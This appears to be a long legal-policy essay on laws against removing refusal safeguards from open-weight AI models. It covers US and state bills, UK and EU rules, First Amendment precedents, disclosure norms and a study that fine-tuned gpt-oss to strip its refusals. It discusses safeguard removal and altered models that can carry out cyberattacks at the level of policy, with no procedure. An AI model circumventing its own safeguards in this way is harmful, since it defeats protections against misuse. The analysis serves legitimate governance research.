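Another California law, the AI Transparency Act (SB 942), addresses people who remove a different kind of safeguard. It requires large providers of systems that generate images, video or audio to embed a hidden disclosure that AI produced the content. A provider that licenses its system must require licensees to preserve this feature, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. The licensee must then stop using the system. A 2025 amendment prohibits sites that offer weights for download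 from knowingly hosting systems that lack the disclosure, starting in 2027.

This scheme burdens the developer, the modifier and the distributor, and a statute against safeguard removal might look similar. It also depends on the developer knowing who its licensees are. The developer of an open-weight image model has thousands of anonymous licensees, and revoking their licenses would not delete their copies of the model.

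SB 1000, a 2026 measure, requires a disclosure that is "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Users can edit an open-weight model's weights, so no disclosure in one is hard to remove. The blog post *Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now* argues that either the feasibility clause exempts open models entirely or the requirement makes publishing them illegal, and the measure's text does not settle which. Any law that required "durable" refusals from open-weight developers would raise the same problem, so its drafters would have to decide openly whether they meant to stop open-weight releases.

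### Federal checks and the FRONTIER Act

Congress had apparently enacted no comparable safety law by early December 2026. At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order creating voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. In August the administration introduced a framework for these pre-release reviews but, as Wright notes, did not disclose what they involve.

The framework exempts open models. This is backwards for safety, because a finding can change what everyone downloads only in the weeks before an open model's release. The argument that many open-weight developers are small or foreign and would not take part is a weak reason to exempt the large American ones.

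The most detailed bill is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in early June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that this turned the minimum set by state law into a federal maximum. Because fine-tuning is a form of development, the draft might also have stopped states from banning safeguard removal, while leaving them free to regulate how people use the resulting models.

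In July, Obernolte and Trahan cut the draft down to its core as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls it "still a visibility bill at heart". Its override of state law is narrower than the draft's and covers only rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, so a state law against distributing certain modified models would probably survive.

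The bill regulates developers in tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. Companies that also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The largest must let a licensed outside body assess them continuously. Fines for breaking these rules run up to $1 million per violation per day, and fines for violating an emergency order to restrict a model run up to $10 million, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

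The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered a model only as a hosted service would therefore have to publish a new report before releasing the weights, which is the right time to require one. The bill's definition of "deployment" also excludes sharing a model primarily to develop or evaluate it, so a developer could give outside testers a version without refusals before release.

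The bill is less clear about people who modify existing models. The more natural reading would leave nearly all of them unregulated, because a frontier developer is an entity that has trained a frontier model with computing power above the 10²⁶ threshold, and someone who spends $4,400 modifying a model has not. But the bill counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" toward that threshold. On a broader reading, a person who altered a model already above it would therefore have made a new frontier model.

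It would also leave a gap in the bill's emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. If Abliteration altered a model above the threshold and sold access to it, the company would not be a frontier developer, so the Secretary could not use this power against it. Other federal agencies could not act on the same grounds either, because the bill makes this procedure the exclusive means of restricting a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk. The drafters may not have intended this, and they could fix it by extending the power to anyone who sells access to such a model.

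Another definition could produce many useless reports. The bill lists unauthorized "modification" of a frontier model's weights among the critical safety incidents that developers must report. This was presumably aimed at hackers, but a developer whose license forbade removing safeguards could regard every altered copy on Hugging Face as an unauthorized modification, while a developer with a permissive license would have nothing to report about equally dangerous copies.

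A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes a simpler approach. Anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies an existing model's weights would be the developer "of that fine-tuned model". The rule has the merit of holding people responsible for their own changes, and it would relieve Meta or Z.ai of responsibility for changes made by strangers. Its effects depend on which duties developers have. If every developer had to publish a risk assessment, a business that adapts a model to its customer-service records would have to write one too, and anonymous uploaders would ignore the requirement.

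### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would go further. According to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would create a duty of care requiring AI companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September.

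A duty of care is a flexible standard, so a court would have to decide how it applies to weights that anyone can alter. Product law often holds manufacturers responsible for modifications they should have foreseen, and developers now know that people remove models' refusals. A court could therefore judge an open-weight model by how it behaves once its refusals are removed. That would give developers a strong incentive to leave dangerous material out of the training data, which seems to be one of the few protections that survive fine-tuning. It could also lead them to release only weaker models.

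The power to block releases threatens open models more than hosted ones. A company can add safeguards to a blocked hosted model and offer it later, but an open-weight developer may have no safeguard to add that would satisfy the government, so a temporary block could become permanent. Such a power would also face constitutional challenges. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) classes restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

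Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, in November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and give the government "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections.

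The most important points in the draft for open-weight developers will be whether they need permission before publishing a model and whether they are liable for versions that others fine-tune. The sponsors' announcement of the outline mentions neither. An emergency power to stop a dangerous model is narrower than a licensing system, because developers can publish unless the government acts. But no one can stop an open-weight model after publication, so officials would have to use the power beforehand for it to have any effect, and developers might start asking for clearance as a precaution.

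Holding developers liable for modified versions of their models would revive the central dispute over SB 1047. The argument for liability is that the developer is the only party who can still prevent the harm and the only one with the money to pay for it. The argument against it is that a developer could do everything current research allows and still be liable for what a stranger did after a few hours of modifying the model. A compromise would hold developers liable only if they failed to test the model without its safeguards before release, or released it despite alarming results. Developers could meet that duty, and it would make removing safeguards in private a normal part of safety testing.

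### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, while these bills were taking shape, the Trump administration was considering a more direct measure, a ban or limits on open-weight models, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). Its main concern was China, whose developers produce most of the leading open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions on foreign companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones.

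In response, the chip company Nvidia organized an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter argued that open weights increase competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications, which lowers costs and spreads the benefits of AI. It also argued that open weights give customers more control, because they can keep their data private, avoid depending on one supplier, and evaluate and adapt models to their own needs. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but added their names within days, after their absence attracted attention, while Anthropic did not sign.

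Anthropic said it opposed a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, argued that the company wanted to prohibit everything that makes them good. He added that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so it would lose nothing from restrictions on them. He also expected limits on open models to backfire because programmers around the world would build on foreign models instead.

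Nvidia's position also serves its business, because every company that runs its own model needs chips, but both companies' arguments have to be judged on their merits. The letter is right about adaptation, which also makes the problem hard, because a hospital that tailors a model to its records and a person who strips out a model's refusals use the same freedom. No license or statute can give users the technical ability to do one without the other.

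The release of GLM-5.3 a month later supported arguments on both sides. Anthropic's tests supported its warning that an altered open model could carry out complete cyberattacks, but a ban on releases by American companies would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing the model in China. A ban that also covered hosting and use could have had some effect within the United States, because a company needs data-center hardware to run a model of that size and would risk its business by breaking the law. Such a ban would also have stopped American researchers from studying the model unless Congress exempted them, and they are best placed to tell the government how dangerous it is.

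In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the bill would let the government block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. A spokesperson called these "sensible policies" that Anthropic had advocated since June.

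Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, made the opposite criticism, judging the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and writing that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Critics could thus accuse Anthropic of wanting too much control over open models and too little over powerful ones. Both complaints could be true, since a company can favor rules that fall mostly on its rivals, but a high threshold for blocking releases would protect open-weight developers at least as much as Anthropic.

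### Models made for abuse imagery

The clearest rules against modified models concern sexual images of children. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, targeted AI tools for producing them. In its original form, the bill made it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply anything made or adapted for creating such images, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The definition included programs and information in electronic form, so it would cover model weights.

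This provision applies to the modifier and the distributor, not the original developer. It is broader than a ban on distribution because it covers adapting a model in private and keeping it. Of the four acts, only publishing a paper is clearly outside it. Code that adapts models to create the images would probably count as facilitating their creation.

Because of the purpose requirement, the offense does not cover most modified models. Someone who removes a language model's refusals in general has not adapted it to produce abuse images, even if it would now describe abuse on request. An image model trained on such images is clearly covered. The hard cases will involve general-purpose image models whose makers removed every restriction and advertised that they had. A court would have to infer the purpose from how the makers presented the model.

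Such a broad offense hinders safety testing. British law already made it a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse images, so developers and child-protection groups could not lawfully check whether a model would produce them. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorize AI companies and organizations such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images online, to test models under official safeguards. The testers could also check for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

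The European Union's AI Act has since 2 December 2026 banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people who did not consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act distinguishes systems from models, which become systems only when someone adds components such as an interface. An online service built on a modified image model is a system, but a file of weights alone may not be. The British wording avoids this question by covering "anything" made or adapted for the purpose.

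Lawmakers could agree on these bans because the images are illegal in all the relevant jurisdictions and no legitimate customer needs a tool designed to make them. A model that answers questions about malware has honest users as well as criminal ones, so a ban on possessing it would stop far more lawful work. The British testing scheme authorizes named organizations in advance, which is sensible when the test itself produces criminal material. It would also work badly for safeguard removal in general, because a graduate student who altered a downloaded model without first obtaining a designation would commit an offense, however carefully the student had worked.

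## Free-speech limits on restricting publication

A US law against publishing ways to remove AI safeguards would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects technical information as well as political opinion. Scientific papers have the strongest protection, and working code has less. No court appears to have ruled on modified weights. Altering a model privately may have no protection, because people who edit a file on their own computers are not communicating with anyone.

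The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so Hugging Face can delete a page without violating it. But a company that sues under a statute faces the same First Amendment limits as a prosecutor, because the legislature created the restriction on speech.

### Two levels of review

*Green v. United States Department of Justice* (Tatel, 2022) sets out the three steps courts usually take. A court decides whether the activity is speech, then whether the law is content-based, and finally whether the law passes the test for laws of that kind. A law is content-based if it applies to speech "because of the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed".

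Content-based laws face strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and most laws fail this test. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. The law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it does not have to be the least restrictive option. For example, a ban on all loudspeakers after midnight would face intermediate scrutiny, while a ban on using loudspeakers to criticize the mayor would face strict scrutiny.

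Computer code is hard to classify because the same text can inform a programmer and instruct a machine. Courts have treated laws aimed at what code does as content-neutral, so a judge's ruling on a ban on safeguard-removal methods could depend on whether the judge sees the ban as regulating information or tools.

### The DVD case

The leading case on code began in September 1999, when Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the decryption keys from a licensed DVD player. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypts films on DVDs. He apparently wanted to make a DVD player for the Linux operating system, which had no licensed player, but the program also let anyone copy a film to a computer.

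Eric Corley published the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly* and ran its website. That November he posted an article explaining how the encryption had failed, with the program and links to other sites that offered it. He posted both the source code, which programmers write and read, and the object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Corley later testified that journalists have to show their evidence, and that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture.

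Eight film studios sued Corley under Section 1201's distribution ban. When a judge ordered him to remove DeCSS, he complied but kept his links to sites that carried it, calling this "electronic civil disobedience". After a trial in 2000, Judge Lewis Kaplan permanently barred him from posting the program or knowingly linking to such sites. Corley appealed, and the Second Circuit ruled against him in *Universal v. Corley* (2001).

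The appeals court agreed with Corley that code can be speech. It reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros is still speech, and so is a recipe, even though the cook needs an oven to use it. But the court gave programs less protection than recipes, because a cook has to understand a recipe and act on it, while a user can run a program with one click and no understanding. The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key, and said a government could restrict keys to jail cells even if some had slogans written on them. Because Section 1201 applied to DeCSS only for its ability to decrypt films, the court used intermediate scrutiny.

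The ban on posting passed that test, even though hundreds of other sites had already posted DeCSS and the evidence that it had increased piracy was only indirect. Congress could have punished only the people who used DeCSS to gain unauthorized access, but a content-neutral law need not be the least restrictive option, and Corley had not suggested a narrower way to prevent instant worldwide distribution.

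Links were a harder issue, because website owners might stop linking to useful pages for fear that one contained DeCSS. Kaplan therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for a link knew the program was on the linked site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and kept the link in order to spread it. The Second Circuit upheld the order without deciding whether the Constitution requires a test this strict. It rejected Corley's argument that the studios also had to prove an intent to cause harm.

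A government defending a ban on safeguard-removal code would rely heavily on this decision. A defendant could reply that such code has a much weaker link to harm than DeCSS did. Running DeCSS was itself the unauthorized access that Congress wanted to prevent, while running safeguard-removal code only changes a file that the user is often entitled to change. Harm follows only if someone then asks the model for dangerous help, gets a useful answer and acts on it.

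On the other hand, the possible harm is far worse than film piracy. The government could also point to the surge in modified models after the free automated tool appeared. The defendant could respond that no serious attacks had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 in its first weeks.

### Encryption source code

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and treated posting it online as a possible export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics professor who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the rules. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that requiring a license for his source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

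Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. According to *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, a report from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, Fletcher thought a licensing system could delay speech only for a short, fixed time and had to allow a quick appeal in which the government must justify the refusal. A dissenting judge regarded encryption source code as a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

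Bernstein's victory did not become a precedent. The full court voted to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, Hug, 1999). The rehearing never took place because the dispute became moot.

The Commerce Department told Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, that he could print his encryption program in a textbook but would need a license to export it electronically, according to *First Amendment Watch*, a column in the *American Journalism Review*. A trial judge held that the program was not protected speech because it was written to do a task. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court chose intermediate scrutiny for the export rules, and because the government had since amended them, it sent the case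 back without deciding whether they were valid.

These cases are most useful against laws that require permission before publication. Belgium's security-research law requires researchers to get an agency's consent before publishing details of a flaw. In the United States, that requirement might be acceptable as a condition of legal protection that researchers choose to seek, but it would probably be an unconstitutional prior restraint if it applied generally to papers on AI safeguards.

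### Matthew Green's book

In 2016 Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and the inventor Andrew Huang challenged Section 1201. Green wanted to sell a book about security research that included code that could bypass protections. Huang wanted to sell a device that defeated the copy protection on digital video, and to publish its code.

In its first ruling on the case, in December 2022, the D.C. Circuit held that Green had no standing to ask for an injunction because he faced no credible threat of prosecution. The court relied on the government's lawyer, who had told a judge at the hearing that Green could legally publish the book even if it contained enough code for a reader to piece together a circumvention tool.

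Huang did face a threat, but Tatel held that he was unlikely to win. The Supreme Court had recently ruled that a city may treat a billboard differently depending on whether it advertises something on the premises, even though an official has to read the sign to tell. Similarly, a court has to read code to learn what it does, but Section 1201 applies regardless of any message the code conveys. The law was therefore content-neutral, and it easily survived intermediate scrutiny because Huang's device would have exposed nearly all protected video to copying.

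Green and Huang then dropped their individual claims and argued that Section 1201(a) was invalid for everyone. The D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected this too. Courts strike down an entire law as overbroad only if its unconstitutional applications greatly outnumber its lawful ones, and much of what Section 1201(a) covers, such as repairing a smart alarm clock, is not expression. The court also found that the exemption process was not a licensing system for speech, because the law regulates breaking digital locks, much as trespass law regulates entering land. It left room for challenges by particular speakers, for instance if the Librarian of Congress granted exemptions based on viewpoint.

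The government's concession is good evidence that a detailed book or paper is legally safe, even if it includes some code. But the concession concerned only one statute and does not bind private plaintiffs. The government could also have conceded this at the start, but Green had to litigate for six years first.

The 2024 ruling is less encouraging for private alteration. The plaintiffs argued that breaking a lock can be a step in creating speech, as filming is. The D.C. Circuit held that the government could regulate it even if it is. The same reasoning would apply to an AI researcher who needs an altered model to write a paper. The paper would have strong protection, but the experiment behind it might have almost none, so a legislature might be able to ban the research even if it could not ban the papers. Researchers therefore cannot rely on constitutional law in place of a research exception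 in the statute.

### Instructions that help people commit crimes

A paper on safeguard removal does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it can help criminals. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of revenge against the government. It held that a state may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A technical paper on how models lose their refusals does not urge anyone to break the law, let alone to do so immediately.

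Detailed instructions are a different problem, because they can help a criminal without urging a crime. The Second Circuit cited one earlier ruling that protected a magazine's description of a dangerous sex act, and others that refused to protect instructions for building an explosive device or evading taxes.

The most important case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a man who had bought it murdered three people in Maryland, following many of its instructions. Their relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. For the purposes of its motion for summary judgment, Paladin agreed that it had intended to help criminals and had known that some would use the book. The Fourth Circuit held that on those facts the First Amendment did not prevent a trial, and Paladin settled in 1999.

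*Rice* would be a poor precedent against an AI safety researcher. Few publishers will concede what Paladin conceded, and the Fourth Circuit warned that the First Amendment may protect people who merely foresee that others could misuse their information. Someone who sold a safeguard-removal guide to fraudsters and advertised it for that purpose would be much more exposed to liability.

Congress wrote a similar distinction into 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), enacted in 1999. That statute covers teaching people to make or use explosives and weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information about them. It applies in only two situations:

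1. The speaker intends that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence.
2. The speaker gives it to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

The maximum sentence is 20 years. An author who only knows that some unidentified reader may be a bomber does not commit this offense. Someone who gave a would-be bomber a modified model so that the model could explain how to build a device might already violate the law, if a court treated supplying the model as supplying the information.

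In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a ban on training foreign groups that the US government had designated as terrorist. The plaintiffs wanted to teach one of these groups, a Kurdish organization, to use international law peacefully. The Court recognized that whether the ban applied depended on what the plaintiffs said, and it applied a demanding test. It stressed that the law covered only help coordinated with designated foreign groups, not independent advocacy. A ban on teaching the general public to remove safeguards would not have that limit.

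### Files for 3D-printed guns

The closest recent parallel to open-weight models is computer files for 3D-printing guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, puts such files online. In the company's challenge to federal export rules, the Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 to let it post its files before trial. Two of the three judges reasoned that the files would stay online even if the company later lost. A court might well use the same reasoning to temporarily block the release of a modified model.

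After the federal government settled that dispute, New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed sued again and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Code is not protected merely because it can convey an idea, just as robbing a bank is not protected merely because it can teach others how to do it.

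According to Krause, whether free-speech protection covers code depends on the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates. Defense Distributed had called its files important technical, artistic and political expression without explaining what ideas they conveyed, and had declined a chance to add details. The court therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether gun files are speech.

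Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code. That may be true in the Third Circuit, which had not addressed the issue before. But the ruling also requires anyone seeking protection to prove that their code is expressive, whereas the Sixth Circuit in *Junger* protected source code as a category.

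Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to resolve this disagreement by deciding whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code or only code with additional signs of expressiveness. The Court requested a response from New Jersey, which filed its opposition on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). The justices had not decided by early December whether to take the case.

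### Are weights speech?

One argument for treating weights as speech is that researchers use them to communicate. A laboratory that publishes a model lets others check its claims and study how the model works. The *Bernstein* panel relied on similar uses of encryption code, including peer review. The Second Circuit in *Corley* was willing to protect even object code, because some programmers can read it. Another argument depends on the public's right to receive information. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment should generally protect the output of AI models, partly because people have a right to read it. A ban on a model would keep people from reading the output it could produce.

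The argument against treating model weights as protected speech is that a training process calculated them, nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what their author meant, and most people download them to run a model, not to study its parameters. Alan Rozenshtein, an American law professor, made this argument in a 2024 article, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Krause cites rulings that treated aeronautical charts as products, like a compass, even though they contain information. A court could treat weights the same way. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide declined to hold, at that stage of the case, that even a chatbot's replies were speech.

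Under Krause's test, the answer would probably vary with the use. A university that shared a modified model with other laboratories to support a paper could show who was communicating with whom, and about what. An anonymous uploader who advertised the same file for cyberattacks would find that harder to show. Some uploaders say they are protesting censorship, but a political motive does not make a functional file expressive.

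Even if weights are speech, a government would argue for intermediate scrutiny on the ground that it is regulating only what the model does. This argument is weaker for a language model than for DeCSS because much of what a language model does is write text. A law against models that will explain how to make a weapon looks content-based because its application depends on the meaning of the text. A law against models that can break into a computer network on their own is easier to defend as a rule about function. Legislators who wanted to restrict modified models would therefore have a better chance if they defined them by what they can do as agents than by which topics they will discuss.

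### A hypothetical statute

Suppose Congress passed the following law:

> No person may publish or distribute any method that disables the safety measures of an artificial intelligence model.

A researcher with a paper ready to publish could challenge the ban immediately and would probably win. The ban applies because of the paper's topic, so a court would use strict scrutiny. Preventing mass casualties or attacks on hospitals is clearly a compelling interest, but the ban is not the least restrictive way to serve it. It covers models too weak to endanger anyone and papers that warn developers about weak safeguards, perhaps including the 2023 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues on how fine-tuning can accidentally damage them. Congress could instead punish people who deliberately help criminals, or restrict the release of the most dangerous modified models, which this law does not clearly cover.

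The government's best argument would be that nobody can withdraw a dangerous method once it is published. Courts have occasionally accepted this argument for technical information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. But the government abandoned the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The basic methods of removing safeguards are likewise already public.

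The statute would also be easier to attack as overbroad than Section 1201, because it targets publishing. It would be vulnerable to a vagueness challenge too, because "any method that disables" might include a jailbreak prompt or a guide to fine-tuning a model on customer-service records. New Jersey's gun law survived such a challenge because it covers specified kinds of digital files that can program a printer to produce one kind of object.

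An intent requirement would change the result. Congress could limit punishment to people who publish a method intending that someone use it for a violent crime or a serious computer crime, or who give it to a particular person they know is planning such a crime. That law would closely follow § 842(p) and would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The knowledge provision would have to apply only to a particular recipient, since nearly every security researcher knows that some stranger might misuse a paper. But like any intent rule, the law would not cover hobbyists who upload code without caring who uses it.

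To reach those hobbyists, Congress could drop the intent requirement and instead limit the law to software whose main function is to remove the refusals of models that can carry out serious cyberattacks. Under *Corley* and *Green*, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which would require the government to show evidence of the danger but not to prove that the ban was the least restrictive option. The government's case would be stronger if the law allowed researchers to share code to check results and did not restrict papers. Congress should write the conditions for sharing into the statute, because requiring an official to approve each release would raise the same objections as in *Bernstein*.

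A ban on releasing models with their safeguards removed would restrict less scientific communication than a ban on publishing the code that removes them, because researchers could still explain and share their methods. A ban on the models seems more likely to survive a free-speech challenge, though the court would first have to decide whether model weights are speech.

### European law

European courts weigh the same interests without fixed levels of scrutiny. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. A state may restrict this freedom by law for purposes that include protecting national security and preventing crime, if the restriction is proportionate and necessary in a democratic society. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also explicitly protects scientific research.

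In Europe, whether code or weights are speech would probably matter less. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that running The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, fell within Article 10, but it found the convictions of two people behind the site justified because copyright holders' rights also needed protection. A court that took this approach to a modified model could move directly to how dangerous the model was and whether a milder rule would have been enough.

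In Europe, it also matters whether information is already public. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on British orders that had stopped newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. It accepted the orders for the period before the book came out in the United States, but not for the period after. A ban on a paper about well-known ways to remove safeguards would face the same difficulty. European governments would probably have more freedom than Congress to restrict publication of a new method, or of a modified model with dangerous abilities, because the court allows them some discretion in judging what is necessary.

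## Publication norms and the rules of hosting sites

Even if the First Amendment keeps Congress from banning papers on safeguard removal, researchers can withhold their code, conferences can reject the papers, and Hugging Face can delete the accompanying models. These private decisions currently affect what becomes public more than any statute does. They are also uneven, because when one site refuses to host something, other sites do not have to follow.

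Most publication norms come from software security, where researchers have argued for decades about when to publish a flaw. Many settled on coordinated disclosure, which works well when a product's maker can fix the flaw.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

A typical case runs as follows:

1. The researcher confirms the flaw and reports it privately to the maker. If several products share the flaw, or the maker does not answer, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report on.
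2. The maker acknowledges the report, reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
3. The two sides settle on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, and CERT/CC allows 45.
4. The maker releases a fix and an advisory.
5. The researcher publishes, sometimes holding back details a little longer while users install the fix.

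The deadline stops a maker from postponing the repair indefinitely. Coordinated disclosure aims for a flaw to be fixed before it becomes public, and in practice it usually is. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws whose fixes were available on GitHub and found that programmers had written the fix before the flaw became public in 97.1 percent of cases, with a median gap of 18 days. The true share must be lower, because the sample leaves out flaws that nobody fixed.

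With an open-weight model, step 4 cannot reach the copies people already have. For some dangers, however, the potential victims are the people best able to respond. If an altered model can find security holes in web browsers, for example, browser makers can fix those holes.

Anthropic took this approach in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected companies. According to Fasano and colleagues, those companies found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had access to similar models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months later.

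A researcher with a new removal method for a model like GLM-5.3 could set the publication date based on how long defenders need to prepare. This makes sense for cyberattacks, but much less for fraud or biological weapons, because a software patch can't protect the people at risk.

### Does publishing a flaw speed its repair?

The main evidence that disclosing a software flaw makes vendors patch it sooner comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006). The paper combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus, and estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch a flaw. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

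These estimates depend heavily on statistical adjustment. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the data, which cover 2001 to 2003, and found that a simple comparison of public and private disclosure does not support the popular belief that public disclosure speeds up fixes. That comparison could also mislead, because the two groups of flaws may differ in other ways, such as severity. Companies have since become much more used to handling reports, so the effect may be smaller today.

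Publication also helps attackers. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes a study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș that used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws attackers had exploited in secret, for an average of 312 days. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. That figure is the extreme in a small sample of flaws that attackers were already using. Disclosure also let victims learn that they were exposed.

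Householder and colleagues studied 75,807 software flaws and found public attack code for only 3,164 of them, about 4 percent. Where such code appeared, the median delay was two days, but some delays were much longer, which raised the mean to 91 days.

Attack dates need careful handling. In their first measurement, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 40 percent of the supposed attack dates were the dates on which someone had published attack code. Of 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, only 15.7 percent had any dated evidence of a fix.

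The most recent study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), compared companies that received Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent before the launch, but the number exploited did not change.

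A surge in disclosure need not produce a surge in attacks if fixes keep up. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic chose the companies and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. Mosk could also see when a vendor released a fix but not when customers installed it.

Only part of this evidence applies to open-weight models. In these studies, disclosure helps largely because it leads to repairs, and copies of a model that have already been downloaded cannot be repaired. The finding that attackers read published research, and sometimes act on it within days, still applies. How much a new paper on removing safeguards would help them depends on what they can already do, and they can already remove refusals from most open-weight models with free software. Public pressure might still lead developers to harden their next models, as it seems to have led software companies to write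 patches, but nobody appears to have measured whether it does.

### The case for publishing

Tests of altered models can correct a false impression of safety. In August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss models after testing how dangerous someone else could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the larger model's refusals, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

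The model as released scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer. After alteration, it scored higher than the human experts. The altered model still scored lower than the experts on another test, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

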